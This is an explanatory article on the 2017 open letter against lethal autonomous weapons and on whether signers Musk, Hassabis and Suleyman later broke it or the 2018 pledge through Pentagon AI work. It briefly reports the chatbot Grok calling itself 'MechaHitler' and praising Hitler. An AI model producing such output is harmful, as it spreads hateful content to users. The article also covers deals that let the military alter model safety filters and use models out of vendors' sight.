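# The 2017 open letter on autonomous weapons and its signers' later military work

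## What the 2017 letter asked for and what its signers promised

In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) companies signed an open letter to the United Nations about lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack people or targets without further human decision. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, organized the letter and released it in Melbourne on 21 August. Its best-known signers were Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two founders of the AI laboratory DeepMind. Some signers, or the companies they run or work for, have since taken military work. Musk's AI company xAI, for example, won an award from the Pentagon's AI office in 2025. Critics say these signers reversed themselves.

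Whether the signers' later military work broke a promise depends on what they signed. Someone who asks states for a treaty on a weapon has not necessarily promised not to build it in the meantime, and a promise not to build it would still allow them to sell an army many other things.

### The weapons and the UN talks

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) describes the weapons most clearly. AI and robotics researchers signed that letter, from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, two years before the founders signed theirs. It gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit certain criteria and kills them. It excludes cruise missiles and drones whose human operators make every targeting decision. By that definition, much of what armed forces buy from AI companies is not an autonomous weapon. This includes tools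 for translation and logistics, and probably even software that proposes targets to an officer, provided the officer really decides.

The founders wrote to the member states of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty from the early 1980s with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. In December 2016 the 123 member states agreed unanimously to begin formal discussions of autonomous weapons, and 19 of them already wanted an outright ban, according to the university's press release, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017). A Group of Governmental Experts was to hold the discussions, and its first meeting was due to open on 21 August 2017.

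The experts' meeting never opened because a small number of states had not paid their dues, and the next one was scheduled for November. Walsh released the letter on the day the meeting was due to start, which was also the opening day of a large AI conference in Melbourne. He told IEEE Spectrum in *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that the public ought to be angry that the talks had stalled over a few hundred thousand dollars.

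### What the letter says

The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) is thirteen sentences long. In the first, the signers say they "feel especially responsible in raising this alarm" because their companies build technology that others may repurpose for autonomous weapons. They welcome the new expert group and say that many of their researchers and engineers would gladly give it technical advice. They also commend its chair, Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India.

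The signers then "entreat" the member states to work hard at finding ways to prevent an arms race in these weapons, protect civilians from their misuse, and avoid their destabilizing effects. They regret the cancelled meeting and urge states to double their efforts in November.

In the letter's best-known lines, the signers warn that lethal autonomous weapons "threaten to become the third revolution in warfare", after the two named in the 2015 letter, gunpowder and nuclear arms. They write that these weapons would allow armed conflict on a larger scale than ever and at speeds people can't follow. Despots and terrorists could use them against innocent populations, and hackers could make them misbehave. The signers say that there is little time to act and that this Pandora's box will be hard to close once opened. They implore the member states to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers."

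The signers themselves offer only to give advice. They don't name any product their companies will refuse to make or any customer they will turn away.

They also never use the word "ban." It comes from the press release, whose first sentence says the founders urged the UN to ban the weapons' use internationally, and it spread from there. A James Madison University notice reproduces the Guardian's headline, *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for outright ban of killer robots* (2017), and the Future of Life Institute titled its own article, by Conn (2017), *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*. At least one reporter noticed the difference at the time. Morris (2017) called the letter "more circumspect" than the press release, although the article's own headline was *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*. Human Rights Watch (2017), which favored a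 treaty, described the letter more carefully as a call for "greater action."

The headlines did have some basis. When IEEE Spectrum asked Walsh how states should provide the protection requested in the letter, he answered that an international ban, like those on chemical weapons and blinding lasers, was "likely the best way." In the press release, Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath Robotics, the first to sign, called for an international ban, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for a treaty banning the weapons. The release quotes neither Musk nor Suleyman. Walsh, who organized the letter, and several signers therefore said they wanted a ban, but a signature alone doesn't show that a signer wanted one.

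### Who signed, and how many

The signers came from 26 countries, and most ran small robotics or AI firms. Besides Musk and the DeepMind founders, they included Yoshua Bengio and Jürgen Schmidhuber, both leading figures in deep learning, and Esben Østergaard of the Danish robot maker Universal Robotics. At least one, Junyang Woon of Infinium Robotics in Singapore, signed as a former naval warfare operations officer.

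Published counts differ because people counted different things at different times. An early copy of *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* in Dutch official records has 89 entries, many of which list several founders of the same firm, and about 115 names. The press release's figure of 116 is close to that number of names, so it must be a count of people. Conn's "nearly 100 companies" fits the number of entries. The institute's page now shows 110 signatures, but these are also entries, and they name about 137 people. The list grew because Walsh kept accepting companies after the release. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, for instance, is on the current list but not the early one.

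Hassabis seems to have been a late addition as well. The Dutch copy and the press release list only Suleyman for DeepMind. A later copy, Stop Killer Robots' *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), lists both men in a joint entry and also has Suleyman's old entry further down, apparently left in by mistake. Conn's article, dated 20 August, already names Hassabis, so the delay was probably a few days at most.

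### The letter before and the pledge after

The 2015 letter was blunter about what states should do. Its last sentence calls for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control." Its signers wrote that most AI researchers "have no interest in building AI weapons," but they promised nothing about their own conduct. They did not oppose all military uses of AI, writing that it could make battlefields safer in many ways, especially for civilians, without new tools for killing.

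The first promise came in July 2018, in the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*. Its signers agree that nobody should ever delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine. They call on governments to create strong international norms, regulations and laws against lethal autonomous weapons. Because these are "currently" absent, they pledge to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. More than 160 companies and organizations and 2,400 individuals had signed by launch day, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018).

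| | 2015 letter | 2017 letter | 2018 pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to states | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | Means to prevent an arms race, protect civilians and avoid destabilization | Strong international norms, regulations and laws |
| Promise about the signer's own conduct | None | None | No part in, or support for, making, trading or using the weapons |
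| Elon Musk | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Demis Hassabis | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Unclear | Signed | Signed |

It is unclear whether Suleyman signed the 2015 letter. Stop Killer Robots (2015) and Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* give partial lists of its signers that include Musk and Hassabis but not Suleyman. The letter had more than 15,000 names by then, so his absence from a selection of a few dozen is only weak evidence that he didn't sign.

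There is no such doubt about any of the three for 2018. Google DeepMind and Clearpath signed the pledge as organizations, but Google, Tesla and SpaceX are not on its list. Musk's promise is therefore personal, and it covers Tesla and SpaceX only so far as running a company that makes such a weapon counts as taking part, though it is hard to see how it would not.

### Three questions for judging what came later

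1. **Did the signer stop supporting a treaty?** This is the only test that the 2017 letter sets by its own words. To fail it, a signer would have to come out against international rules, or work against them. Saying nothing more about the subject is a weaker thing, and most signers of most open letters do exactly that.
2. **Did the signer help make or use lethal autonomous weapons?** This would break the 2018 pledge. The evidence will often be poor, because the line between a weapon that waits for a human decision and one that does not may come down to a software setting. Gariepy told IEEE Spectrum of knowing no feature that both marks that transition and allows an outsider to check it easily.
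3. **Did the signer only take other military work?** Neither text forbids this. The 2018 pledge starts from the premise that AI will play a growing part in military systems, and asks people to distinguish acceptable uses from unacceptable ones, which makes little sense unless some are acceptable.

The hard cases lie between the last two questions and depend on what "support" means. Suppose a company sells an armed force a general-purpose AI model on terms that allow any lawful use, and the force later builds the model into a weapon that picks its own targets. The company did not make the weapon, but its chief executive may have supported making it, and the pledge contains no definition that would settle this. A reasonable reading is that the answer depends on what the company knew and whether it could have set a limit but chose not to.

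### Did the 2017 letter imply a promise?

Many critics would call this approach too lawyerly. The founders wrote "as companies," about technology they were building, and claimed a special responsibility because of it. They warned of repurposing, which is what happens when a firm sells general AI tools to a military that is working on autonomous weapons. Walsh told IEEE Spectrum that the second letter was meant to show that industry stood behind the researchers of 2015, who had asked for a ban and disowned any interest in building AI weapons. Bengio said in the press release that the use of AI in these weapons "hurts my sense of ethics," which people do not usually say about something they would feel free to sell later. The signers also received credit from headlines about a ban, and they could have said so if they meant something narrower.

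But the letter itself offers only technical advice from its signers and leaves everything else to states. This approach is coherent, because if the danger is an arms race, one firm's abstention does little to stop it while its rivals carry on, so it makes sense to ask for a rule that binds everyone. Few people call someone a hypocrite for campaigning for higher taxes without paying extra in the meantime. Those closest to the matter also did not think in 2018 that the signers had already made a promise. The Future of Life Institute announced that year's pledge as the first time that AI leaders had taken "concrete action" after years of voicing concerns. *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), an article carried by the US Defense Department information center DSIAC, likewise called it the first time that those involved had pledged individually not to develop the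 technology.

The reply is correct that the 2017 letter did not contain a promise. The critics still have a weaker complaint, that a founder who raised this alarm and then built the weapon would look insincere, with or without a treaty. The dispute matters for anyone who signed in 2017 and not in 2018, but it hardly matters for Musk, Hassabis and Suleyman, who all made the explicit promise eleven months later.

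### What states did with the request

The Group of Governmental Experts began its work, but nine years later it had produced no binding rule. By the autumn of 2026 most governments wanted to move on to a treaty. On 22 October a group of 50 states, including Ireland, Brazil, France and Germany, called for a strict mandate to negotiate. They planned for 25 days of talks in Geneva during 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules. The United States largely held that each state should impose its own controls in line with the existing law of war. Britain did not back the 50 states. The 2018 pledge page lists China among 30 countries that had endorsed a ban.

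The decision fell to the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed through the final night. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 began the week with clear majority support. By Friday the protocol had become a "framework protocol," a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still called for states to negotiate an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate." By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate," and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

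States accepted that version shortly before dawn on 21 November. They will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, again by consensus, but have not committed to making it binding. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames the United States as well as Russia. According to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), advocacy groups blame the obstruction largely on Russia, though the United States also wants fewer restrictions. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on an agreement to start by the end of 2026.

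The 2018 signers said they made their promise because there were no laws against autonomous weapons. There are still none, and the pledge gives no other end date.

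## Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI: from the letter to Pentagon weapons work

Musk was already a military supplier when he signed the 2017 letter. That May, his rocket company SpaceX had launched a spy satellite for the US National Reconnaissance Office. *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*, Tangermann's article for the website Futurism, describes the company's earlier government contracts as covering access to space and military satellites, but not weapons systems. Neither the letter nor the 2018 pledge forbids that kind of military work, and a careful reader in 2017 would have known that Musk was willing to deal with armed forces.

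The case against him therefore rests on the military work his companies have added since. Most of it came through xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and which Musk merged into SpaceX in February 2026.

### The 2025 award

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with xAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI had received the first such contract on 17 June. Each of the four contracts had a ceiling of $200 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*. The Pentagon would get access to language models, cloud computing and "agentic AI workflows," in which a model carries out a series of tasks instead of answering one question at a time. CDAO said the work would span a "variety of mission areas" and gave few other specifics, as Mathews (2025) reported in *Elon Musk spent months slashing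 federal contracts*.

The $200 million is a ceiling, so it doesn't show how much xAI has earned. Even the full amount would be small for Musk, whose companies had by then won more than $38 billion in US government contracts, by Mathews's count. The award counts only as other military work, and three competitors received awards on the same headline terms.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, objected that September on different grounds. Days before the award, Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" and praised Hitler. Warren questioned whether the military could rely on such a product, what xAI might do with sensitive government data, and whether Musk had benefited improperly from his months running the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency. A former Pentagon contracting official said the award to xAI "came out of nowhere" after the Pentagon had spent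 months considering the company's rivals, according to her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025).

That press release doesn't mention the 2017 letter or the 2018 pledge. Neither does the letter that Warren (2026) sent to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth the following July, although she asks him directly about lethal autonomous weapons. She argues that the Pentagon was wrong to trust xAI, and her argument doesn't depend on whether Musk signed either document.

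### Grok in classified systems

In February 2026 xAI agreed to let the military use Grok in the classified systems where the military does its most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and battlefield operations. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that xAI had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard. Anthropic, whose Claude had until then been the only model in those systems, was refusing to accept that standard, partly because it wanted to keep Claude out of fully autonomous weapons.

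On 1 May the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, named SpaceX among eight companies whose AI it would put on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). On 31 August it added Grok to GenAI.mil, its platform for everyday staff work with sensitive but unclassified data (DefenseScoop, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

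The word "lawful" excludes very little here because, as Warren points out, no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. An internal policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Pentagon can rewrite that directive, and Warren asked Hegseth whether he planned to. So xAI seems to have kept no contractual right to object if the military builds Grok into a weapon that picks its own targets, though it is hard to be sure because the Pentagon has withheld the contracts. Warren asked Hegseth for the full text and urged SpaceX to release its own, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026).

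The 2018 pledge rules out "support" for autonomous weapons, and whether these terms count as support depends on what xAI knew and what choice it had. xAI must have known what it was conceding, since Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting over the same limit at the time. It probably couldn't have won the contract with the limit included, because officials were insisting that Google and OpenAI accept the same standard, but it could have turned the contract down. xAI has only given permission, though, and nobody has shown that the military put Grok into such a weapon.

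### The drone-swarm contest

Musk's companies reportedly entered a contest for weapons technology that winter. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group launched a $100 million prize challenge for software to control drone swarms by voice. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported in February, citing people familiar with the matter, that SpaceX and xAI were competing. Reuters could not verify the report.

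A commander would speak an order, and the software would turn it into digital instructions and coordinate many drones, in the air and at sea, to carry it out. Coordinated drone movement is well-established technology, but getting a whole network to pursue a target autonomously is much harder, according to the sources Tangermann cites.

The contest was to last six months and had five phases, moving from software to real-world tests. The later phases included target acquisition and finally engagement, or attacking the target, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. A defense official said at the launch that the interaction between people and machines would directly affect how lethal the systems were.

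OpenAI also took part, through a partner, Applied Intuition, but limited its contribution to functions such as voice control. Its technology would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or select targets. SpaceX and xAI, by contrast, were reportedly working together on the entire project. Anthropic also submitted a proposal, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but the company withdrew in February.

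The contest should have ended around July 2026 on its original schedule. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have announced a winner, and it is unclear how far Musk's companies got.

This step is directly relevant to whether Musk helped to make lethal autonomous weapons. The 2018 pledge covers development as well as manufacture and use, so he could have broken it without winning the contest or delivering a drone. Whether he did depends on what the software was meant to decide without a human.

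### Grok and the strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The most specific public evidence about Grok's part in the war comes from a lawsuit over air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in April over the gas turbines that power a data center for Grok. On 15 June the government asked the court to dismiss the case and attached a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO.

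Stanley wrote that the Grok Gov Model, a government version of Grok, runs in the Maven Smart System, the software for Project Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting program. Stanley said the model supports missions there "including targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment" (quoted in The Debrief, 2026). This is good evidence that Grok was supporting targeting by June.

The sentence that made headlines is less clear about what Grok did. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) says that Grok, working through Maven, had enabled US forces to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. But the subject of Stanley's own sentence, as The Debrief quotes it, is "MSS frontier workflows," which presumably means processes in the Maven Smart System that use advanced AI models. He gives the strikes as an example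 of Grok's uses and credits Grok with "greatly increased operational efficiency." A judge would naturally conclude that Grok did the work in those 96 hours, but Stanley doesn't quite say so in his declaration, which was meant to keep xAI's turbines running.

The difference matters because Maven first ran on Claude and, as Middle East Eye's *US used Musk's Grok AI to deploy 2,000 munitions during Iran war* (2026) points out, Stanley gave no dates for the 96 hours. News of xAI's classified deal came only five days before the war began, and defense officials admitted at the time that replacing Claude would be very difficult. The military reportedly used Claude in its attack on Iran (Fortune, 2026). *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP report published by Space War, says the government had to acknowledge in March that Claude was still in use for the war.

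Published strike figures suggest that Stanley may have meant the first 96 hours of the campaign. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Stanley said in May that the campaign had used Maven to strike 13,000 targets over 38 days, according to a summary from Fudan University. At that average of about 340 a day, three more days would bring the total to roughly 2,000, which matches the figure in the declaration.

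Stanley may have been describing the first four days, but a later burst of 500 strikes a day would also match the description. If Stanley meant the first four days, the agreement to let Grok into classified systems was just over a week old at the time, and Claude was probably used for much of the work. The declaration doesn't establish that Grok was used in those strikes.

The filing also isn't evidence of an autonomous weapon. As eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* notes, it does not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions independently. The Debrief reported that Grok had "fired" thousands of missiles, which goes well beyond anything it quotes from Stanley. If officers chose the targets with Grok's help, this was military work other than autonomous weapons, though about as closely tied to killing as such work gets.

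Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes, which gives some reason to doubt how much the officers chose. Craig Jones, who studies war at Newcastle University, told the Guardian that AI recommends targets "much quicker in some ways than the speed of thought." Many officers can work in parallel, so the pace alone doesn't show that they approved strikes without thinking. But the pledge's signers objected to handing the decision to kill to a machine, and an officer who approves whatever the software proposes has largely handed over that decision.

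### Project Meridian

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth appointed Musk a co-director of Project Meridian, a 120-day study of the future of warfare that is due to end in late January 2027. Palmer Luckey, a founder of the weapons maker Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House, are also co-directors (McKay 2026, *The Future of War Is These Four Jerks, Apparently*).

In the same speech Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he wants in place by October 2027 with its own budget and authority to buy equipment. He said the military needed "mass drones" alongside its expensive missiles. According to *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, an article for The Intercept (Turse, 2026), the four-paragraph memo that set up Project Meridian says little more than that the United States must "dominate" new ways of fighting based on AI, autonomy and other technologies.

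Turse mainly objects that the project puts military contractors in charge of planning what the military will need. SpaceX and Anduril could both benefit from the project's recommendations on autonomous weapons, as McQue and Bowman (2026) noted for NPR in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*.

If Musk, as co-director, recommended buying lethal autonomous weapons, he would find it hard to deny that he supported their development, even though writing a study is not making a weapon. His appointment is also the first step described in this section that bears on the treaty. In 2017 he asked states to prevent an arms race in these weapons, and he is now advising one of those states on how to dominate the field. That state also resisted a timetable for binding rules at the UN talks this autumn. Still, a government can arm itself while it negotiates, and taking the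 post does not amount to opposing a treaty.

### Did contracts outweigh principle?

Tangermann quotes the 2017 letter and the 2018 pledge, and writes that government contracts have "seemingly become too lucrative to remain ethically consistent." Bloomberg is milder. It describes the drone contest as a "potentially controversial departure" for Musk and cites his earlier opposition to "new tools for killing people," a phrase from the 2015 letter. The pledge is much better evidence for the critics because Musk promised something in it.

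The charge is plausible but weakly supported as an account of his motives. The contest's entire $100 million prize can hardly have tempted him by itself when the merger of SpaceX and xAI valued them at $1.25 trillion. Later orders might have, since a new command with its own budget could buy drone swarms in large numbers, and SpaceX already depends on the Pentagon's goodwill for other business. It won a $739 million contract days before Musk hosted Hegseth at its Texas site in January, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract*. But Musk may equally have come to believe that the United States needs these weapons because its rivals will build them.

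Musk's companies did not respond when reporters asked about the 2025 award, the classified deal, the contest or Grok's arrival on GenAI.mil. When Musk introduced Hegseth at SpaceX, he talked about the importance of manufacturing and said the company wanted "to make Star Trek real," according to a War Department transcript.

The pledge covers development, so it doesn't help Musk much that entering a contest is not fielding a weapon. A better defense is that the voice commands put a human commander in the system by design. Several defense officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate orders and not control how the drones behave, according to The Decoder. Anthropic submitted its proposal while it was refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, so at least one company with a firm limit thought it could compete without crossing it.

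The strength of this defense depends on what the commander says. If he names each target and the software only gets the drones there, a person has made the decision to attack. If he tells the swarm to destroy any armored vehicles it finds along a road, the drones select and attack targets without further human decision, which makes the swarm a lethal autonomous weapon even though a person gave the order. Restricting generative AI to translation wouldn't prevent this, because other software in the swarm could select the targets. The Pentagon's public description is compatible with both kinds of order.

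OpenAI joined the contest in a narrower role that ruled out target selection, but there is no report that SpaceX or xAI set the same limit. If they worked on every phase through to engagement, as the reports suggest, Musk kept his 2018 promise only if a person had to approve each target. Nobody involved has said publicly that this was required.

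## DeepMind's founders at Google and Microsoft: Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman

Unlike Musk, who controls the companies whose contracts are at issue, Hassabis and Suleyman have spent most of the years since 2017 as executives at companies that other people run, so it is harder to say which decisions were theirs. But DeepMind, which they founded with Shane Legg, had a stricter rule than either the 2017 letter or the 2018 pledge, and that rule is no longer in force.

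### The limits DeepMind started with

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, after Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms, according to *DeepMind and Google*. One term barred military use of DeepMind's technology. The contract is not public, but Transformer quotes the promise as covering "military or intelligence purposes." When a TIME reporter described the clause to Hassabis in 2025, he did not dispute it (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*).

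The clause ruled out all military work, which neither the letter nor the pledge called for. It bound Google, not Hassabis personally, and disappeared over several corporate restructurings, according to TIME.

The first open conflict was over Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video. Suleyman had become a leading voice inside DeepMind against military uses of its work, and he clashed with Google when it joined the project, according to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind Co-founder Leaves Google After a Rocky Tenure*. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the project, and Google let the contract expire.

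In 2018 Google also published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue. According to Transformer, these included weapons whose main purpose or use is to injure people or directly help to injure them, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms." The weapons clause was broader than the 2018 pledge because it also covered weapons fired by humans. But the principles were narrower than DeepMind's sale terms, since they let Google sell a military anything outside those two categories. Under these principles, Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022.

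### The argument that democracies should lead

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the exclusions for weapons and surveillance. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced new principles that day in Google's *Responsible AI*, a post that never mentions weapons, surveillance or the military. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI has become a general-purpose technology, and many companies and governments now develop it.
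2. Countries are competing for leadership in AI while world politics grows more complicated.
3. Democracies should lead, guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights.
4. Companies and governments that share those values should work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and "supports national security."
5. Google will therefore judge each project by whether its benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks, within widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

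The conclusion doesn't follow from the rest. A company can work with democratic governments on national security and still refuse to build weapons, as Google had done for years. Hassabis's examples of what Google ought to contribute were defenses against cyber and biological attacks, and the old weapons clause would hardly have prevented Google from working on those. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in 2026 over its military work, makes a similar objection. He argues that even if democracies lose unless they arm themselves with AI, Google could still supply AI for the uses it accepts and refuse the others.

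In interviews, Hassabis gave the wide availability of powerful models as another reason. He told Axios that much of the technology had become a commodity (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025). He told Perrigo that anyone can use an open model for anything, so Google's real choices concern its "bespoke" work. He said that work would concentrate on areas such as cyber defense and biosecurity, where he thinks Google has a moral duty to help.

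This argument has some merit, because withholding a product achieves little when the customer can download a close substitute. The same argument also weakens the claim that democracies need Google's help. But the Pentagon would not be pressing companies so hard for access to their best models if open ones were good enough.

None of this rebuts the case for a treaty. One company may doubt that abstaining will help when rivals are building autonomous weapons, but the founders gave the same reason in 2017 for asking states to act together. Hassabis seems to see the difference. He told Axios that he still didn't think "we should have lethal autonomous weapons, but some countries are building them." He questions whether rules are achievable. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said that rules on AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that agreement was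 getting harder.

The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without committing states to a binding rule, which supports Hassabis's point about the difficulty of reaching international agreement. The United States was one of the states resisting binding rules, so the outcome also counts against any hope that democratic leadership will bring restraint by itself. A defender of Hassabis could say that a treaty which democracies kept and others secretly broke would be worse than none. That objection is serious because outsiders find it hard to check what a weapon's software does, but the 2025 post doesn't include it.

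Hassabis has not publicly opposed a treaty. He told Perrigo that the world needs international standards for building and using AI systems. In July 2026 he proposed a federally overseen American standards body for the most advanced models (ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*), but that proposal concerns AI models in general and would do little about weapons.

Hassabis has been less convincing about his own consistency. He told Perrigo that he didn't think he had compromised on the 2014 terms. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he said, arguing that Google had always weighed benefits against harms. Even if it had, it also used to rule out certain weapons outright, until a change that Hassabis himself announced. He went from a contract that barred military use to describing some defense work as a moral duty, which is a reversal, though not of anything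 he signed in 2017 or 2018.

### Anthropic's refusal

Google's 2025 award from CDAO was for prototypes, as were those of its three competitors. The Intercept obtained the contracts through a lawsuit. They describe tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making," with applications from logistics to "warfighting" (Biddle, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). According to Turner, a memo of 9 January 2026 gave the Pentagon's AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

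Anthropic's contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. In late February the Pentagon gave the company a deadline to drop those limits. It refused, and the administration declared it a supply-chain risk and blacklisted it, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Anthropic sued, and Turner reports that a judge later called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation." But by September 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models, according to Constantin's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026).

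So by the time Google signed, its executives knew that an AI company could refuse these terms and roughly what it would lose by refusing. Google is much larger than Anthropic and could probably bear the loss better, although it has more government business at risk.

### Google's contest exit and its classified deal

Google refused one military project that winter. On 11 February, a few weeks after submitting its proposal, it told the government it was leaving the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest. It cited a lack of "resourcing", but the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg (*Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026). This is the best evidence that some limit on weapons work survived the 2025 change.

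Some Google employees wanted a firmer limit. In late February about 250 of them, by Turner's count, signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist and a signer of the 2018 pledge, to stop any deal that crossed red lines like Anthropic's. In April over 580 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work, because Google would have no way to see what the military did with its models in that work.

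Google was negotiating safeguards with the Pentagon in mid-April, according to OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026). It signed the deal on 27 April, the day the staff letter came out (Bloomberg, *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). The deal amended an existing contract and gave the Pentagon access to Gemini, Google DeepMind's family of models, for "any lawful government purpose."

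As of September, the government had not released Google's classified contract, so its wording was known only from press reports. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* quotes the key passage, under which Google's AI is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, including target selection, and "should not be used" for either without "appropriate human oversight and control."

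That seems much weaker than what Anthropic wanted, though it sounds similar. "Should not" reads as advice, and nothing in the quoted text defines "appropriate." The agreement also gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions and requires it to adjust the model's safety settings and filters when the government asks (Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*). Google would probably not learn of a breach of the agreement, because classified networks have no connection to the public internet. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes the terms as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's.

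Google said publicly that it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security (Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026)). Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote in a memo to staff that Google had worked with defense departments since its earliest days. He added that it shared the field's consensus that current AI is not suitable for autonomous weapons without human oversight (Value The Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). He did not explain in the memo how Google would know whether the Pentagon agreed.

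Google would presumably argue that selling general access to a model differs from building a weapon. That distinction is valid but limited. It explains how the company could leave the contest in February and sign in April, but it doesn't address the repurposing that the founders' own letter warned of.

### What Turner proposed to Hassabis

Turner tried to stop the deal from inside and published a long account of the attempt after he left. A shorter version appeared in Transformer. This is one participant's account, and he mostly describes private conversations rather than quoting them. He tells readers that they can't verify his descriptions.

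In March, Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for the terms on which Google should sell AI to governments. It would bar Google's models from any system that selects and attacks targets unless a person had appropriate control over each attack. A neutral auditor would check compliance. Missile defense and logistics would be exempt. The proposal would also bar using bulk data to profile people not already under investigation. If a customer insisted on "all lawful use," Google would ask for the legal memos behind each intended use and decline any use that failed its standards. A seven-person review body would advise on contracts, and a yearly report to the company's AI staff would disclose any case in which executives overruled that body.

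Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April. By Turner's account, Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They did not answer at first, then referred him to their subordinates, who liked the proposal but said a response would take months. Turner went back to the senior staff, warned them that time was short, and heard nothing more. Google signed less than four weeks after his first message. Turner acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about.

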